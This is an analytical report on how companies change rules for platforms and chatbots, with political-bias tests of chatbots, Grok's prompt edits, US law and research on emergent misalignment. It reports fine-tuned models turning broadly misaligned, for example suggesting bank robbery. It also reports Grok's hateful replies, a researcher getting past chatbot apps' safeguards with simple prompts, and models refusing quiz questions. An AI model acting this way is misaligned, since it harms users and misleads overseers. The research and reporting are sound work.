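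The February change may still have been a response to the new administration. It suited conservatives who complained that chatbots refused their questions, and it came five weeks after Meta loosened its rules. But OpenAI had been collecting feedback on the first draft since May 2024, and users of every political view disliked refusals. The January edit is even harder to read as a favour to Trump, because it removed something close to what he later demanded. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) reports that OpenAI deleted a statement that AI models should be "politically unbiased by default".

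### Meta's Llama 4 and Robby Starbuck

Meta went further than OpenAI by saying which way models leaned. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading language models had historically "leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and blamed the text available on the internet. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused under 2% of questions on such topics, compared with 7% for its previous model, Llama 3.3. It also reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok.

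Meta's diagnosis was reasonable, since several researchers had found the same lean, but Meta did not publish its questions, so outsiders could not check the improvement. Its choice to compare Llama with Grok suggests a political motive, given Musk's complaints about "woke" chatbots. Meta had also just rewritten its hateful conduct rules in ways that mostly pleased conservatives. That rewrite makes a political motive for Llama more plausible than the date alone would, but it is evidence about the company's general direction, not about the decision to retrain a model.

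Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot, Meta AI, had falsely stated that he took part in the Capitol riot. Under the settlement in August, he became an adviser to Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI. His grievance was real, and he sued before the "woke AI" order existed, but Meta could have corrected a false statement about one person without giving him a say on political bias in general. The joint statement announcing the settlement named no adviser from the left. It is not publicly known what, if anything, Meta has changed on his advice.

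### How OpenAI and Anthropic test themselves

OpenAI's test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. It phrases each topic in several ways, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, to see whether loaded wording pulls the model off course. Another model then scores the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
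- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than its predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an article critical of the test, points out that OpenAI never defines "bias". Most of the five faults the test measures concern how the model behaves towards the user. The test would detect a chatbot that flatters a partisan, but a calm answer that tilts the facts slightly could score well.

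Anthropic tests for political lean by giving a model the same task from two political sides, such as explaining why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better and then why the Republican one is. A grading model checks whether both answers are equally thorough, engaged and well argued. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, similar to the matched prompts in M-26-04. Claude Opus 4.1 treated both sides evenly in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%.

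The month before Anthropic published these results, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, publicly attacked the company, so it had a reason to advertise its neutrality. But Anthropic reported that it had trained models for political even-handedness since early 2024, well before Trump's return to office. If so, the political climate may explain why it published the test but not why it adopted the rule. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic again asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive subjects.

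Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests as opaque, because outsiders cannot tell whether developers could game the tests or whether the two tests measure the same thing. The criticism applies less to Anthropic's test, because Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted the arguments in their answers into left and right. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the reporters used the API, which lets other companies build a model into their own software. They turned off personalisation and limited answers to 30 words. The results below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, alongside scores from Anthropic's test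 of earlier models.

| Developer | Even-handed pairs in Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4) | Not tested |
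| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab | Not tested | 50% (Arya) |

The four developers that appear in both tests rank in the same order, but the gaps between them are far wider in the Post's test. The two tests used different models and different tasks. In Anthropic's test, a model argues for each side in turn, and it can do that equally well for both while still favouring the left when a user asks what to think. GPT-5.5, for instance, backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system, and gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once.

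Those answers fall short of OpenAI's rule against taking a stance on moral questions. The 30-word limit may have contributed, because it is hard to describe two positions fairly in so few words. But it cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit.

Like the earlier tests of Grok, the Post's tests measured political lean, not accuracy. The Decoder notes that on some of the topics, the right-leaning position conflicted with scientific consensus. The company Forum AI did check accuracy. In 2026, it asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found factual errors in nearly 36% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

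Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. On transgender rights, it gave only right-leaning answers, which matched Musk's position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on that subject. This is plausible given how xAI changed individual answers in 2025, but the test cannot show whether the answers came from an instruction or from training.

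### Whether models moved right after 2024

A single test can't show whether a model's political lean has changed, so in late 2025 Brookings repeated David Rozado's 2024 method, with the same wording, on seven chatbots. The researchers used two political quizzes, asked every question three times in fresh conversations and took the most common answer. They found no meaningful shift to the right in the mainstream chatbots other than Grok.

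Grok moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements about economic and social issues, but the Pew Research Center's 16-question quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, a chatbot that Gab built to be conservative, scored at the far right on both quizzes, but in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the quizzes and the Post's test, but the contrast also suggests that training a model to pick conservative options in a questionnaire has little effect on the arguments it writes in its own words.

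Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 usually answered the quiz questions, with added context, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, mostly refused, even after repeated requests. Brookings suspects that Anthropic added safeguards. Sonnet 4.5 came out two months after the "woke AI" order. Again, the timing is the only sign that politics played a part, and refusing to answer the quiz favours neither party.

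### Convovo's forced choice

On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. Convovo is a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University. It named each race but not the candidates, and told the models to name one person, adding, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Both models could search the web, and each answered three times per race.

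Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The 92% is a share of the answers that named a Republican or a Democrat, although IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) presented it as a share of races. The counts below come from Convovo's public data, as reported in 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), with the smaller categories worked out by subtraction.

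| Answers, with web search | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT chose the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok chose the Republican in 66%. Each model refused more than a fifth of the time, even when told not to hedge. When they did choose, the candidates seem to have mattered little. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

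OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which it says it designs to be objective by default. Convovo's results partly support this, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question. However, Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Parikh got past the apps' safeguards with simple prompts and then received similar recommendations. The API also matters because other companies use it to build products for the public.

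Search affected the two models differently. In a trial of 30 races without web search, Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in three. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 and a Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was already in the model, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found.

Convovo's larger follow-up makes it less likely that Grok refused only because, without the web, it did not know who was running. The follow-up listed the candidates' names and parties, turned search off and covered all 479 races. Grok refused all three times in 441 of them, compared with 43 for GPT. But this version changed two things at once, and seeing the party labels may itself have made Grok more cautious.

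The sources also differed. Grok's searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, posts on X in 41% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and IBTimes UK notes that it favoured outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok looked up immigration, taxes, energy and crime, and the choice of issues partly determines a model's answer.

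### What users see and notice

People rarely ask for voting advice in the words Convovo used. In the last four days before the midterms, researchers at Princeton University had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask it election questions from their own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. This supports OpenAI's objection that ordinary users do not get the answers Convovo got.

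In preliminary results, the Princeton researchers found that when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved towards the user's party. The shift was very small (0.10 standard deviations) and came mostly from what the answers emphasised. Two AI judges scored the answers without knowing which ones were personalised. OpenAI's rules count selective emphasis as a form of steering, so even this small effect goes against them. But the answers move in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, which a company trying to please one party would not want.

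Users can also notice a lean. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed with Republicans. Respondents rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least, the same order as in the Post's test a year later. They rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, despite Musk's marketing.

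Users perceived less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral, so a short instruction can reduce the problem without new training data. But the ratings measure perceived slant, and a reader may call an accurate answer biased because it is unwelcome.

### Separating rules from training data and search

None of these results is good evidence that OpenAI has a rule favouring Democrats. Its published rules forbid an agenda, and GPT's preference persisted without web search, so the model's training is the likelier source. The preference could come from the text GPT learned from or from the people and models that rated its answers during fine-tuning, and testing finished answers cannot show which. OpenAI is still responsible for the result because it chose to release the model, and Google's scores in the Post's test show that a developer can get much more balanced answers.

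The effect of search on Grok's answers could still reflect a decision by xAI, because xAI trains the model and the model writes its own search terms. Convovo also found that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (units of text) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These tokens might only explain how to use the search tool, or they might include political instructions. Conservative sources alone do not guarantee conservative answers. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network, cited only a few outlets in the Brookings test, most of them conservative, and still scored as left-leaning on both quizzes.

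The New York Times could isolate the effect of Grok's system prompt by swapping one version for another, but outsiders can do this only with published or leaked instructions. To test a rule built in through fine-tuning, they would need two copies of the model, one trained with the rule and one without, which normally only the developer can make.

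## Where platform rules and AI rules behave alike, and where they differ

The table compares the two platform cases with three AI cases. The Grok column covers the political instructions that xAI published in July 2025 and leaves out the edits and faults that the company disowned.

| | X, 2022–23 | Meta, January 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 |
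|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Musk, the new owner | Zuckerberg | xAI, after Musk's complaints | A broad group of staff | Hegseth and Trump |
| Trigger | The purchase | Error rates and, probably, Trump's election win | Answers that Musk disliked | Unclear: user feedback or the new administration | Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits |
| Stated reason | Free speech | Moderation had "gone too far" | Truth, and bias in the media | Intellectual freedom | The military should decide on lawful uses |
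| Notice | Some changes announced, others not | Announced on the day | Posted on GitHub, perhaps after use began | Published with the new version | A three-day ultimatum |
| Speed | Layoffs in days, hate speech rule in five months | Written rules the same day | Days | Nine months after the first draft | Five days from refusal to designation |
| What outsiders could see | Policies, and posts until Twitter cut off access | Both versions of the policy, and Meta's own statistics | Prompts, with gaps | The text, not the training | Court records |
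| Measured effect | Hateful posts up 38% relative to ordinary ones | Automatic removals down 51% | More than half of 41 answers moved right | None isolated | Agencies dropped Claude, but Anthropic kept its limits |
| What was reversed | The misgendering rule, in part | Nothing major | Main line dropped on 8 July, a version back within a week | Nothing known | One court blocked the wider bans, another upheld a designation |

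The effects of changing Grok's prompts are better established than those of changing X's content rules. The New York Times could swap Grok's prompts without changing the rest of the system, whereas hate speech on X began rising before any rule changed.

### Control, announcements and the language of neutrality

In four of the five cases, a company changed its own rules without needing anyone else's permission. OpenAI involves more people in such a decision than X or Meta did, but they all work for OpenAI. In the fifth, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change its policy. Officials could end contracts and threaten the company, but only Anthropic could make the change.

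A company can change a written rule by announcing it, but behaviour may change earlier or later. Enforcement at Twitter probably changed before the written rules did, while the behaviour of OpenAI's models can change afterwards. Musk needed moderators and software to put a rule into effect at Twitter, whereas a few lines of text were enough at xAI.

Companies and officials also use the same words for opposite policies. Musk promised free speech and then restricted the word "cisgender". Trump's order requires neutrality but names only one dogma, DEI. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI told the court that it had developed Grok "to answer only evidence and reason, without regard to political correctness". xAI accused Colorado of trying to embed the state's own views in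 AI. Nine months earlier, xAI had instructed Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased. A company's claim to be neutral is therefore poor evidence of what its rules do. Testing the rules on matching cases from both political sides gives much better evidence.

### Hosted speech and generated speech

US law strongly protects X when it decides whether to show a post that a user wrote. Courts have not settled how to treat Grok's answers, which come from xAI's own software.

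In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could moderate content. An appeals court had sided with Texas, reasoning that moderation is "not speech" and that the state could protect "a diversity of ideas". The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, explaining that the First Amendment can protect a company that selects and arranges other people's speech, and that a state may not interfere to impose its own idea of ideological balance. It sent both cases back to the lower courts.

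It is less clear whether chatbot developers have the same protection. In a separate opinion in the case, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that if people decide to remove certain posts and write an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out their choice, and the First Amendment protects it. She was less sure about algorithms that do not carry out such a choice. By this reasoning, xAI's "politically incorrect" instruction looks like protected expression, because people at the company chose it. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are harder to defend as anyone's expression, because xAI said it had not wanted them.

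In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, the Free Speech Center reported. She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive that output. The free-speech group FIRE argues that she broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. xAI raised the question more directly when it sued Colorado, calling model development an "expressive act" and citing *Moody*, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The court may never answer it, because a judge paused enforcement in April after a joint motion from xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported, and Colorado's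 legislature then passed a narrower replacement, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

Platforms have a second protection that chatbot developers may lack. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 230, part of a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Meta, whereas a chatbot's answer has no other author to sue. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Section 230 "almost certainly" does not cover AI-generated content, and noted that Character Technologies had not tried to use it as a defence.

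The courts have not drawn a clear line. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes two California cases in which judges found that Meta might lose the protection if its AI tools rewrite advertisements, depending on how much the tools contribute. Users contribute to a chatbot's answers too. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), the legal scholar Jess Miers argues that it is hard to blame a company if a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. Musk made a similar argument about Grok in July 2025, but it would be weaker in that case because xAI's own software included an instruction for Grok to match its users' tone.

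A developer may also have trouble claiming both protections. If Grok's answers are xAI's own expression, as the Colorado lawsuit implies, xAI can hardly argue that someone else provided them. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in 2024 when it treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own speech and denied the company immunity under Section 230.

AI companies can still win lawsuits without Section 230 protection. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because the chatbot came with warnings that it could be wrong, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. But the risk of lawsuits gives outsiders a way to influence AI companies that they mostly lack with platforms. Robby Starbuck could sue Meta because its own chatbot had made the false claim about him, and the settlement made him an adviser on political bias. He would have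 had little chance against the company if a Facebook user had posted the same claim.

Starbuck has since sued Google over its earlier chatbot, Bard. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Delaware judge let the case proceed in July 2026, including Starbuck's claim that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. His source for that claim is the chatbot itself, which is weak evidence. Still, if the case continues, Google may have to hand over records of how it trained the model. Lawsuits over a platform's decision to leave a post up rarely reach that stage.

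The public also blames AI companies more for what their models say than it blames platforms for what users post. Twitter never apologised for the slurs its users posted after Musk bought it, and hate speech stayed high for months. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI switched off Grok's replies the same day and apologised within the week. AI companies thus have a stronger reason than platforms to undo a change that produces offensive answers, though that reason is weaker when the change adds a slant few people notice.

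### How training on one subject changes answers on others

A platform rule directly affects only the posts it describes. When Twitter deleted its sentence on misgendering, its spam rules stayed the same. Changing a platform rule can still have wider effects through people's reactions, as when users posted more slurs because they expected Musk to allow them. Fine-tuning a model on one topic can directly affect its answers on others, because it changes the numbers inside the model that produce all its answers.

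Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues showed in 2025 that the effects of fine-tuning can spread well beyond the training task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list some of the harmful answers in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, including suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly.

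How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. In a control experiment, they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

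OpenAI researchers then repeated the experiment with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer and two kinds of wrong answer to each. When they tested the trained models on 44 unrelated prompts, only those trained on wrong answers were broadly misaligned. Asked for ways to make money fast, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Making 25% of the training answers wrong was enough to cause misalignment in health, although code needed 75%.

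Training data that looks harmless can also make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to more than 60% as the training answers became more obviously wrong. The researchers also taught the model false versions of 12 news events, using either text that described a world in which the false version was true or text that simply told the model to assert it. The first method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. The researchers suspect that the misalignment comes from training a model to state what it still represents as false.

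This could matter for political training. If xAI had trained Grok to repeat the falsehoods in X users' June 2025 replies to Musk, the harm might have spread well beyond the subjects of those replies. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested no political claims, and xAI has not said whether it used the replies.

Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona" because it is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. On this account, the model can already imitate such characters, and training on bad advice makes it do so more often. Nadaf blocked a similar set of patterns while training another model, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random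 patterns had no effect. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate learning the advice from becoming misaligned more broadly.

Other researchers doubt that a persona is the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should study how the model generalises from its data and stop treating it like a person. Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each theory comes from different models and data, so nobody has properly tested the theories against each other.

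The size of the effect is also uncertain. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models and 13 training sets and found that two models that misbehave at the same overall rate can do so in very different ways. Nadaf could not reproduce the difference between insecure and educational code in a smaller model's answers. If anything, the educational version did slightly worse.

It is also unclear how easily a developer could undo the damage. Wang and colleagues reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly quick recovery in another model, but the recovery largely disappeared once they made the good and bad training answers equally long. While a platform can reverse a rule change by restoring the old wording, a developer that goes back to a saved copy of its model loses whatever else it has taught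 the model since.

### How little training it takes to change a model's politics

Political views spread from one subject to others in a similar way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained one version of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions and another on left-leaning answers. The answers were factually defensible, named no party or politician, and passed OpenAI's checks on training data. Each model then shifted in the direction of its training on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.19 to the right for the first model and 0.17 to the left for the second.

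Training on non-political topics also shifted the models' politics. A set of 100 answers about music, with country songs for one model and pop, indie and hip-hop for the other, moved the models in opposite directions. Fifty answers giving human resources advice, written to stress structural causes and the affected employee's perspective, moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15. A company could therefore change a chatbot's politics by accident while training it for office work.

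Users would probably notice less of a shift than these numbers suggest. On a separate set of opinion-poll questions, the economics training moved the models only 0.04 to the right and 0.02 to the left. The shifts were also smaller in another model, Gemma-3. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data halved the leftward shift and nearly removed the rightward one. Some of the change was not a move left or right. The right-leaning economics model gave more extreme answers than the original to leading questions from both the far left and the far right, so the training may also have weakened its general restraint.

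Earlier studies had set out to change models' politics. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado reported that he needed only modest computing power and little data to make left-wing and right-wing versions of a GPT model. He used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and trained the models on magazine articles, book excerpts and generated answers. *PoliTune* (2024) steered open models towards a chosen ideology, and *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports political shifts from two to three dozen training examples.

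But not every shift after fine-tuning comes from the political content. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning often changed models' scores on that quiz whatever the training text was about. Graham and colleagues' results are more convincing because training on the same questions with opposite answers moved the models in opposite directions. But their "balanced" economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so a developer cannot assume that balanced training text will leave a model's political leaning unchanged.

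Grok still leaned left on many subjects after years of Musk's complaints, even though a few dozen examples can shift a model. xAI had a harder task than Graham and colleagues, who only had to shift their models. It also had to keep Grok accurate, useful and fit to publish. Musk complained that attempts to make Grok less "woke" too easily produced "mechahitler". The laboratory results make that plausible, since small training sets can push a model further than anyone intended, but they don't confirm it because xAI has not published what it trained Grok on.

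### Why a prompt edit is different

None of these fine-tuning studies can explain the effects of Grok's prompt edits on its own, because editing a prompt does not change the trained model. When Grok brought up South Africa under unrelated posts in May 2025, the instruction most likely applied to every reply, so the behaviour did not have to spread from one subject to another.

The effects of a prompt also seem to spread less to other subjects than the effects of training. Graham and colleagues put five of their economics examples into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1 instead of training on them. This reproduced most of the shift that training caused on economics but much less of the shift on other subjects, especially for the right-leaning examples.

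Still, a prompt can cause broad misalignment under certain conditions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of reckless advice into the prompt of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and then asked it unrelated questions. They varied whether the advice was harmful or safe and whether the prompt included an instruction to continue in the same style. The table shows the share of misaligned answers for financial advice.

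| Advice in the prompt | No instruction to continue | Told to continue in the same style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0% | 54% |
| Safe | 0% | 0% |

Neither the harmful text nor the instruction had any effect alone, but together they affected more than half of the answers. The later Grok 4.1 showed a similar effect when the harmful advice appeared as its own earlier answers (35%), but almost none when it appeared as the output of a software tool (under 2%). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such effect in a simpler version of the test. In another test, on Gemini, a system message telling the model to treat the text as untrusted evidence eliminated the effect.

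The July 2025 posts fit this pattern fairly well. Hateful threads on X supplied the harmful text, and Grok was under instruction to reflect a thread's tone, which meant continuing it. Two days earlier, xAI had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X, which may have worked like Liu and colleagues' system message. But most of Grok's worst posts were direct replies to hateful threads, so imitation could explain them without any spread to unrelated subjects.

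The X posts in Grok's training data may also have made it more willing to imitate, but raw posts alone may not have been enough. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on generated questions and answers based on the same documents did.

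### One company with an unusual owner

Musk controls both X and xAI, so X and Grok are not independent cases. Grok may show how Musk behaves rather than how AI developers in general behave. Other developers' records support this objection, since Brookings found no meaningful shift to the right in mainstream chatbots other than Grok, and Anthropic gave up government business to keep its two limits.

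Meta loosened its platform rules without a change of owner, and three months later it advertised Llama 4 as leaning less to the left. This suggests that a change of government can push a company's platform and its AI in the same direction, although nobody outside Meta has measured how much Llama's political leaning changed.

Any developer can edit the system prompt of a chatbot it runs, as xAI did, and staff can make the change without an order from the owner. According to xAI, one of its employees did this in February 2025 to protect a powerful boss, and staff at another company could do the same.

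So the objection doesn't show that nothing similar could happen elsewhere, but it is a much stronger argument against treating Grok as typical. Only xAI has clearly written its owner's opinions into a chatbot's instructions, and Musk publicly complains about individual answers unusually often. Better evidence would come from a change of control at another large developer, if researchers had asked its models the same political questions before and after.

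## What makes behaviour rules hard to change

Musk and Zuckerberg could change their platforms' rules without anyone's permission, but others could still make a change expensive, expose it or forbid it. Advertisers, regulators and Meta's Oversight Board have put pressure on the platforms, mostly without restoring the old rules. AI developers face some of the same pressures, and OpenAI and Anthropic also have company structures that limit what an owner can do.

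### Advertisers

Many large advertisers cut their spending on Twitter in 2022 because Musk's ownership worried them. The company's revenue that year was $4.4 billion, about 90% of it from advertising, according to Social Media Today. In 2025 X sold $1.8 billion of advertising, about 55% less than in 2022. SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, blamed lost advertisers for a drop of $595 million in 2024.

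How many advertisers have returned to X depends on what counts as returning. X's global head of advertising, Monique Pintarelli, said in January 2026 that 97 of the top 100 had come back, but she gave no spending figures, according to Digiday's *‘More focused on advertising than ever before’*. Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* cites two outside sources whose figures suggest a much weaker recovery. The data firm Sensor Tower found that more than six in ten of the biggest advertisers from 2022 were still buying ads on X, but spending a fraction of what they had before. Ebiquity, which audits advertising for large multinational companies, counted 40 clients spending on X in 2022 and a provisional seven in 2025. Some companies may not know they are advertising on X, because Google's automated ad-buying can place their ads there.

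Later in 2026, well-known companies such as Comcast, Amazon and American Express were among X's ten biggest US advertisers, according to Digiday's *X’s advertiser base is beginning to resemble its pre-Musk era* (2026). But the top ten also included xAI and SpaceX. SpaceX bought xAI, X's owner, in February, so their advertising on X now mostly moves money within one company.

In August 2024 X also sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies, alleging that they had used the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to organise an illegal boycott. The federation had set up GARM in 2019 to develop common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. Two days after X sued, GARM announced that it was closing because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

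A federal judge dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2026, ruling that X had not shown harm from an antitrust violation, even if it had lost revenue (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*, 2026). The federation still settled with X in July and promised never to revive GARM or create a similar programme (Sriram, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*, 2026). X's appeal against ten advertisers continues, with support from the US Justice Department (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands respond that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors.

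Advertisers cost X a great deal of money, but Musk did not restore the rules he had dropped. X's lawsuit also made it riskier for advertisers to act together, even though the first ruling went against X.

Pressure from advertisers is probably weaker on AI companies, which depend more on subscriptions and business customers. SpaceX can also afford to lose advertisers. According to its share prospectus, Anthropic will pay it $15 billion a year to use its data centres, more than eight times X's advertising sales in 2025. Business customers may have more influence, since a bank or airline would not want its chatbot to praise Hitler. The version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses in 2025 gave more neutral answers than the public one. OpenAI has begun selling advertising, so advertisers could gain some influence there too. However, companies left X because they feared their ads would appear next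 to offensive posts, and a slight political slant in a chatbot's answers would give them much less reason to leave.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has promised to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law. In 2021, for example, the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Trump but ruled that it could not be open-ended, and Facebook then set a limit of two years. The Board's recommendations on general policy are not binding.

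Meta did not consult the Oversight Board before announcing its new rules in January 2025. That April the Board complained that Meta had announced them hastily and departed from its regular procedure. The Board advised Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, which Meta still has not done, and Meta accepted only part of the Board's advice on expanding Community Notes. The Board considers human rights standards as well as Meta's rules, so it could in theory order Meta to take down a post that the new rules allow. But it would have to do this case by case, and Meta can rewrite a rule for billions of users in a day.

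Meta's Oversight Board still exists, whereas Musk disbanded Twitter's Trust and Safety Council. Meta has to respond publicly to the Board's recommendations, so outsiders know which ones it declined.

A similar board would have more trouble with a chatbot. A ruling on a Facebook post settles what happens to that post, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks. To have much effect, the board would need authority over the system prompt or the specification, and Meta never gave the Oversight Board that kind of authority over its rules.

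### European action against X

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to be open about how they work. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the law. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X was fined for breaching its transparency duties. Its paid blue ticks deceived users about who was behind an account, its archive of advertisements was unreliable, and it did not give researchers proper access to data. The Commission did not fine X for dropping its misinformation rules or for tolerating more hate speech.

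X has since agreed to improve its advertising archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027, and an outside auditor will then check the results. The EU's board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

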